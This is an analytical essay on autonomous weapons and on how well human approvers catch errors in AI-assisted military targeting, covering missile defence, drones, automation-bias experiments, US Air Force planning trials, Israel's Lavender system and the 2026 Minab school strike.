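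The two statements might be compatible if a drone can pick a target without performing every other part of the mission. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets with AI. Such claims come largely from the armed forces and companies involved, and wreckage can show that a drone carried a powerful computer but not whether a person chose its last target. By 2026, automatic target recognition and navigation assistance were routine in Ukraine. It is still unclear how often a drone attacked something no person had chosen.

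### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Larger uncrewed aircraft can leave the decision to fire to a person elsewhere. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet, shot down a target drone in a test. Boeing, its manufacturer, says a crewed fighter found and tracked the target, and an operator aboard a separate radar aircraft had authority over the engagement and approved the shot. The Ghost Bat moved into position and fired the missile.

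Long-range air combat often leaves time for that approval. Two jets 60 kilometres apart, flying towards each other at 300 metres a second each, would meet in 100 seconds, although one may have to fire well before then. At close range, an operator elsewhere might have only a few seconds. If jamming cuts the link, the aircraft can turn away without firing. Its owner may lose an expensive aircraft or a chance to attack, but no crew is aboard, so self-defence is a weaker reason for automatic fire than on a warship. The test had no enemy trying to break the link, so it is weak evidence of what commanders would allow after repeated losses.

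### Planned strikes on fixed targets

A factory or bridge will usually still be there in an hour. If a factory makes 48 attack drones a day, postponing a strike by an hour to check who is inside would let the enemy make two more. Planners can weigh the harm those drones could do against the lives at risk in the strike, but a crew with 20 seconds to stop a missile can hardly make that kind of comparison.

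Extra time helps only if someone uses it to find new information. In May 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby but got its location wrong. The databases that should have warned them listed the embassy at an old address, so further checks against the same records did not help. An intelligence officer questioned the location before the strike, but it went ahead. Asking someone who knew the city could have helped more than getting another approval.

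A large number of targets can create time pressure even when each one could wait. Rechecking 1,000 targets, roughly the number US forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran, would take 500 hours at half an hour each, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. A large force can find that many people, and it can do much of the work on fixed targets before a war begins. Targeting software may help collect the evidence, but saving those hours is a poor reason to drop human approval.

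A good decision can also go out of date during a long flight. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second takes 67 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres, and workers might arrive at an empty factory in that time. Some missiles, including newer Tomahawks, can receive new orders by satellite during the flight. For others, planners can choose an hour when the building is normally empty and make the approval expire if the launch is late.

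### Limits that can replace individual approval

In combat, the pressure to let machines act without waiting for a person is strongest in defence against fast missiles, especially when many arrive at once, because a delay of half a minute may mean losing a ship and hundreds of lives. A jammed drone also cannot wait for a person, but if it is made to abort, usually only the drone and an opportunity are lost. The pressure is weakest for planned strikes. Missile defence therefore has the best case for replacing case-by-case approval with limits that people set beforehand.

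#### Missile defence

The type of target matters most. A ballistic missile falls steeply from heights that no fighter can reach, so software can separate it from aircraft with some confidence. An anti-radiation missile can look much like a descending jet, and the battery that shot down the Tornado mistook it for one. A battery that suspects an anti-radiation missile can sometimes switch off its radar for a while instead of firing. This avoids killing a friendly crew, but it leaves the battery blind and may not stop a missile that has stored the radar's position.

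Limiting how long a battery stays in automatic mode could greatly reduce the number of aircraft exposed to a mistake. Suppose Patriot batteries in 2003 had used automatic mode for only ten minutes around each of the nine ballistic missile attacks, or 90 minutes in all. At the average rate of 57 coalition sorties an hour, about 85 sorties would have begun in that time, compared with 41,000 over the whole month. A separate sensor would have to give the warning that starts each ten-minute period. If the battery relied on its own radar, the false track that led to the F/A-18's loss would have switched automatic mode on.

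Area limits work best when the weapon has a short range, because pilots can easily stay out of the area it covers. A gun with a range of 2 kilometres covers about 13 square kilometres, while a missile with a range of 70 kilometres covers about 1,200 times as much. For longer-range missiles, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. But crews have to know where the corridors are, and a damaged aircraft may be unable to stay inside one.

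#### Drones that search for targets

For drones, the surroundings can matter more than the software. Suppose a recognition program correctly flags 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. In a stretch of front line with ten military vehicles and one civilian car, fewer than 1% of the vehicles it flags would be civilian on average. In a village with two military vehicles and 40 civilian cars, more than half of the flagged vehicles would be civilian.

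Limits on area and time also have to be set together. If the nearest civilian road is 5 kilometres from the search area and cars travel at 15 metres a second, one could arrive in about five and a half minutes. A drone that searches for four minutes would probably find only what was there when the commander last looked. If it searched for 20 minutes, a car could reach the area from 18 kilometres away. Limiting targets to tanks and other armoured vehicles would further reduce the danger to civilians, although the enemy could waste the drones with decoys.

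In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground. He is right that a street is harder to interpret than the sky, since a person crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. But the Patriot shootings and Flight 655 show that airspace can be dangerously cluttered too, so warships and missile batteries need tight limits even though they face fewer ambiguous objects than an infantry patrol.

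In 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan when, after 20 hours of fighting, he approved fire on what radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all indicated was the enemy. His soldiers fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions, but that a person should still make the decision. In a town, civilians are present at every hour in any area a commander could mark out, so limits on place and time cannot replace a person who looks at each target.

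## Whether a human approver catches the machine's mistakes

Human review of each target protects civilians only if the reviewer notices when the machine is wrong. In experiments, people have caught anywhere from a minority to most of a machine's mistakes, depending largely on whether they could check its advice. The evidence from real wars is thinner and comes mostly from unnamed officers and officials.

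### Experiments on identifying targets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these ten, an adviser suggested an answer after the person had given theirs. The suggestion was sometimes wrong, and the person could keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

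People changed 23% of their answers after getting advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate was about 19% among people least familiar with AI, 29% among the moderately familiar, and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures include people who followed good advice, so they measure willingness to take advice more than automation bias. Many people had good reason to take it, since they were right only 53% of the time in the practice rounds, where guessing would have scored 50%.

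In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which people could check the algorithm's advice against a guide. Across all of these rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

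An approver also misses a mistake if he has already made it himself. The cadets were wrong in 23% of practice rounds and the public in 48%. If each group was wrong as often in the real rounds, then by a rough estimate the cadets would have missed 31% of the algorithm's wrong answers (23% plus 8%) and the public 66%. Most of that gap comes from the cadets' greater skill at recognising the aircraft, and the rest from their greater resistance to bad advice.

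Both groups also seemed to reject a lot of good advice. Kahn and colleagues count "algorithm aversion", the rejection of a correct recommendation, in 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's. These figures are probably too high, because the paper seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the algorithm agreed, so there was nothing to change. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, about four-ninths of them with algorithmic advice, which makes roughly 524 rounds, close to the 516 that the paper counts.

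The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young public. This is encouraging if such descriptions are true. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the public had answered three years before the cadets.

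#### When people cannot check

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people advice from a robot and no way to verify it. They tested 135 students in a laboratory and then 423 American adults online, none chosen for military experience. In each of 12 rounds, a person saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the person had to remember which symbol it had. The robot then gave its advice, and the person could reconsider before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

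The robot had warned people that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that it agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the students changed their identification 58% of the time and the online group 67%. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% among the students and from 65% to 41% in the online group, below the 50% expected from guessing. A talking humanoid robot swayed people only slightly more than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

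People were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which suggests they took the killing seriously.

They had some reason to trust the robot. Someone who is right 65% of the time should usually defer to an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and people did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves. They also couldn't easily have discovered that it was useless, because nobody told them which answers were correct. An adviser with 80% accuracy would have agreed with them in about seven of the 12 rounds, and the random robot agreed in six. An approver who is unsure of his own judgement and never learns the outcome can hardly tell a good machine from a bad one.

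People don't defer to machines on every kind of question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But people may act differently under pressure than their written answers about trust suggest.

None of these experiments tested network defenders, aircraft mechanics or serving officers choosing real targets. But they show that the share of errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on his skill and on what he can check. In the earlier model of when review is worthwhile, that share is a fixed number.

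### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments have tested military personnel on making plans, but not on catching errors in them. The table combines reports by Breaking Defense with two Air Force accounts, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026).

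| Trial in 2025 | People alone | AI tools | Quality of the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, summer: varied problems, from strikes to refuelling | The baseline | About seven times as fast, with three times as many valid solutions | Errors "on par with human error" |
| Second, August: matching weapons to targets | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds | "On par" with people, but some plans would not have worked |
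| Third, September: plans across air, sea, space and cyberspace | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans valid | Under one minute | 97% of plans valid for the best tool |

In the second trial, the tools produced plans about 400 times as fast as people. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the press release, which praised the tools' accuracy, with Major General Robert Claude's statement days later that not all the plans were viable. Both accounts could be right, because people make many unworkable plans too.

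The errors were hard to see, such as a plan that used a sensor unsuited to the weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that Claude wanted to keep a human in the loop for the foreseeable future to make sure the plans would work. But two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At a minute per solution, one person would need more than 100 hours to read one tool's output. In practice, the reviewer would read only the few solutions that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would need as much testing as the plans.

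The 97% in the third trial is from a comparison of the best of several tools with people working outside their specialities. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put the planners under stress, with about 20 pages of unfamiliar material to absorb. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

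Even so, a tool that was right 97% of the time would be difficult to supervise. If a reviewer caught half of the bad plans and wrongly rejected a tenth of the good ones, he would stop one or two bad plans and about ten good ones out of every 100. He would make more mistakes than the machine, though his review could still be worthwhile if a bad plan would get a crew killed.

The Air Force has continued the trials. DefenseScoop reports that a wargame in May 2026 showed that AI tools could significantly improve command and control. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a test of joint battle management by the Air Force and Space Force. The most useful next step for studying human control would be to give planners a mix of good and bad AI plans and count how many bad ones they approve.

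### Israel's Lavender system

The best-known report of weak human review concerns Lavender, software the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the sources said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army had examined a sample of several hundred of Lavender's choices and found about 10% wrong.

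If both figures applied to everyone on the list, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days, and about 3,700 of the names would have been mistakes. Confirming that each target was male would have removed some of these, but not a man whom the software had confused with someone else.

The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the report that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute the army's use of Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

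Outsiders cannot tell without the army's records whether 20 seconds was typical, what counted as an error in the sample, or how many people on the list the army attacked. The 10% error rate also depends on who counts as a militant, since listing a man who once helped an armed group might be an error under one definition but not another.

The explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer is not much more reassuring for civilians. Commanders who accept a lower level of confidence get more targets and more mistakes, just as a maintenance officer who lowers the threshold for replacing pumps gets more needless repairs. If the procedure allows an officer to approve anyone above a certain score, he can follow it exactly, without any automation bias, and still approve the wrong man. More careful officers would not solve that problem, because the procedure itself allows the mistake.

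### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Trump administration at first blamed Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

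Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from a September Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays the findings, reports that the school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound, and that the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. Commercial satellite pictures showed separate walls and entrances by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures a year later. An analyst noted some of these changes in 2019, but in a system separate from that database.

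An earlier New York Times report said that targeting officials had relied on satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But judging by the commercial pictures, an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and football field. The official image may have been older or less clear, or officials may have misread it.

#### What inquiries have established about AI

Maven combines intelligence and helps staff select targets. According to Bloomberg's account, cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, it helped cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff at US Central Command also relied on it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, denied responsibility for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and said nothing showed that its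 software was to blame.

No public evidence shows that AI chose the school by itself. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets in the campaign, but that does not establish how the school got onto the target list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The Pentagon has not released its full investigation, so it is still unclear whether Maven proposed or ranked the school, what the approving officer saw, and how long the officer spent on it.

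The officials' accounts may also be biased. People involved in a disaster have reasons to blame software or staff cuts, and Palantir has a business to protect. The outdated database entry is the best-supported part of the story, because outsiders can use the satellite pictures to check how the site had changed.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two February strikes, including the one on the school. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having "accomplished nothing for human rights". The finding is about whether the attacks were legal and does not establish what Maven did.

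In March, before these details emerged, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Later accounts point to a different danger, because the missiles went where people sent them and those people were relying on an incorrect record.

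If the officials are right, the staff at Central Command made what psychologists call an error of omission, which means failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The West Point experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation. Its results are therefore weak evidence about a case like Minab, because a cadet who is good at resisting bad advice might still fail to look for a problem that the software didn't flag.

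### Who finds out that the machine was wrong

Mechanics can learn from a program's mistakes because they can examine the part. If the program flags a pump as failing, they can take the pump apart to check. If the program misses a fault, the pump eventually breaks. After a few months they know roughly how far to trust the program. The crew of the USS Mason, for example, ignored faulty prompts and later followed more of the corrected ones.

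Network defenders learn about false alarms quickly because users complain when their laptops are wrongly disconnected. The defenders can then reconnect the laptop, or restore a damaged system from a backup. Missed intrusions are harder to discover because a patient spy may stay hidden for years. A defender may therefore come to think that the software raises too many alarms when it raises too few.

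Targeting officers often learn the least about whether they approved a mistake. The explosion destroys much of the evidence, the site may be in enemy territory, and the dead cannot prove they were civilians. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the records are biased if a military assumes that the people it kills are combatants unless someone proves otherwise. The world learned about the Minab strike because the building was a school full of children. If the missiles had killed four men in a house, the database might still list the house as a correct target.

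How often people learn whether the software was right greatly affects how quickly they can judge it. Suppose one version of a program is wrong 5% of the time and another 15%. After 100 known results, the first will have made about five mistakes and the second about 15, which is usually enough to tell them apart. A maintenance depot might have those results within weeks. If investigators establish the truth about only one strike in 20, a targeting staff would need 2,000 strikes to get 100 known results. The approver in combat therefore needs the most help before the decision.

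### How to improve weak review

#### Minimum review time

Requiring an officer to spend at least ten minutes on each target would prevent 20-second reviews, but it would also limit the pace of a campaign. Twenty officers working eight hours each could approve at most 960 targets in a day, slightly fewer than US forces struck in the first 24 hours against Iran. Commanders would have to add reviewers or strike fewer targets, and either would probably reduce mistakes.

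But extra time helps only if it brings new information, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed. Holbrook's volunteers could study the final picture for as long as they liked, but the symbol they needed had gone, so most still deferred to a robot that answered at random. The cadets had at most ten seconds to identify each aircraft, but they did better with a guide in front of them. The two studies' tasks and participants differed too much for a direct comparison. Still, ten more minutes with the same outdated record would not have revealed the school in Minab.

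Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Such steps reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. They may not be enough for choosing targets, because Holbrook's volunteers gave their own answer first and then abandoned it. A stronger rule would keep a target off the list if the officer and the software disagree, until someone finds new evidence.

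#### A second source

Checking the target against evidence from outside the targeting database would have done more to protect the school. Suppose the database is wrong about ten of 1,000 targets, and recent pictures reveal nine of those errors. Checking the pictures then leaves one error. If the second source is copied from the database, all ten errors remain, and the officer feels more certain because two screens show the same thing. Adding a second approver who reads the same screen creates the same problem.

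People can also provide the second source. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams map where civilians live and work, and they look for ways to attack that are less dangerous to them. The Pentagon had cut these teams before the Minab strike, and officials told Bloomberg that no team member reviewed the site beforehand.

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. That is promising, but nobody has said how many errors it misses. If officers assume that the tool will catch every outdated record, they will repeat the mistake that officials say contributed to the strike.

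#### Training on known failures

General courses on AI may do little to help officers catch mistakes. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background in AI were the most easily swayed by an algorithm, although a survey cannot show that their background was the cause. Training in the task itself has better support, since an officer who can recognise a school from the air has less need to trust the machine. Officers should also practise on real mistakes made by the software they use, such as mistaking a clinic for the barracks it used to be.

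Better software makes this training more important, because people who rarely see a machine fail tend to stop checking its work. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently very accurate. If a program's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and its reviewer goes from catching half of the errors to a tenth, the errors that get through still drop from 50 to nine per 1,000 outputs. But the reviewer now catches only one error per 1,000 outputs, so he can no longer be the main safeguard.

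#### Planted errors

A force can measure its reviewers' attention by slipping false targets into their work and counting how many they approve. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of the objects they were searching for when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

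If trainers plant 20 errors among 1,000 targets in an exercise and reviewers catch 12, the reviewers' true catch rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, which is too wide a range to plan with. If reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors over several exercises, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. Commanders could then use a measured rate instead of a guess to decide whether review is good enough for a given kind of target.

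The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. A school that the database lists as a barracks would test whether reviewers open a recent picture, whereas a tank in the middle of a lake would test only whether they are paying attention. Exercises are the safest place to plant errors. If a force also tests its reviewers during a war, the software must block every planted target before it can reach a weapon, and someone other than the reviewers must check that the block works.
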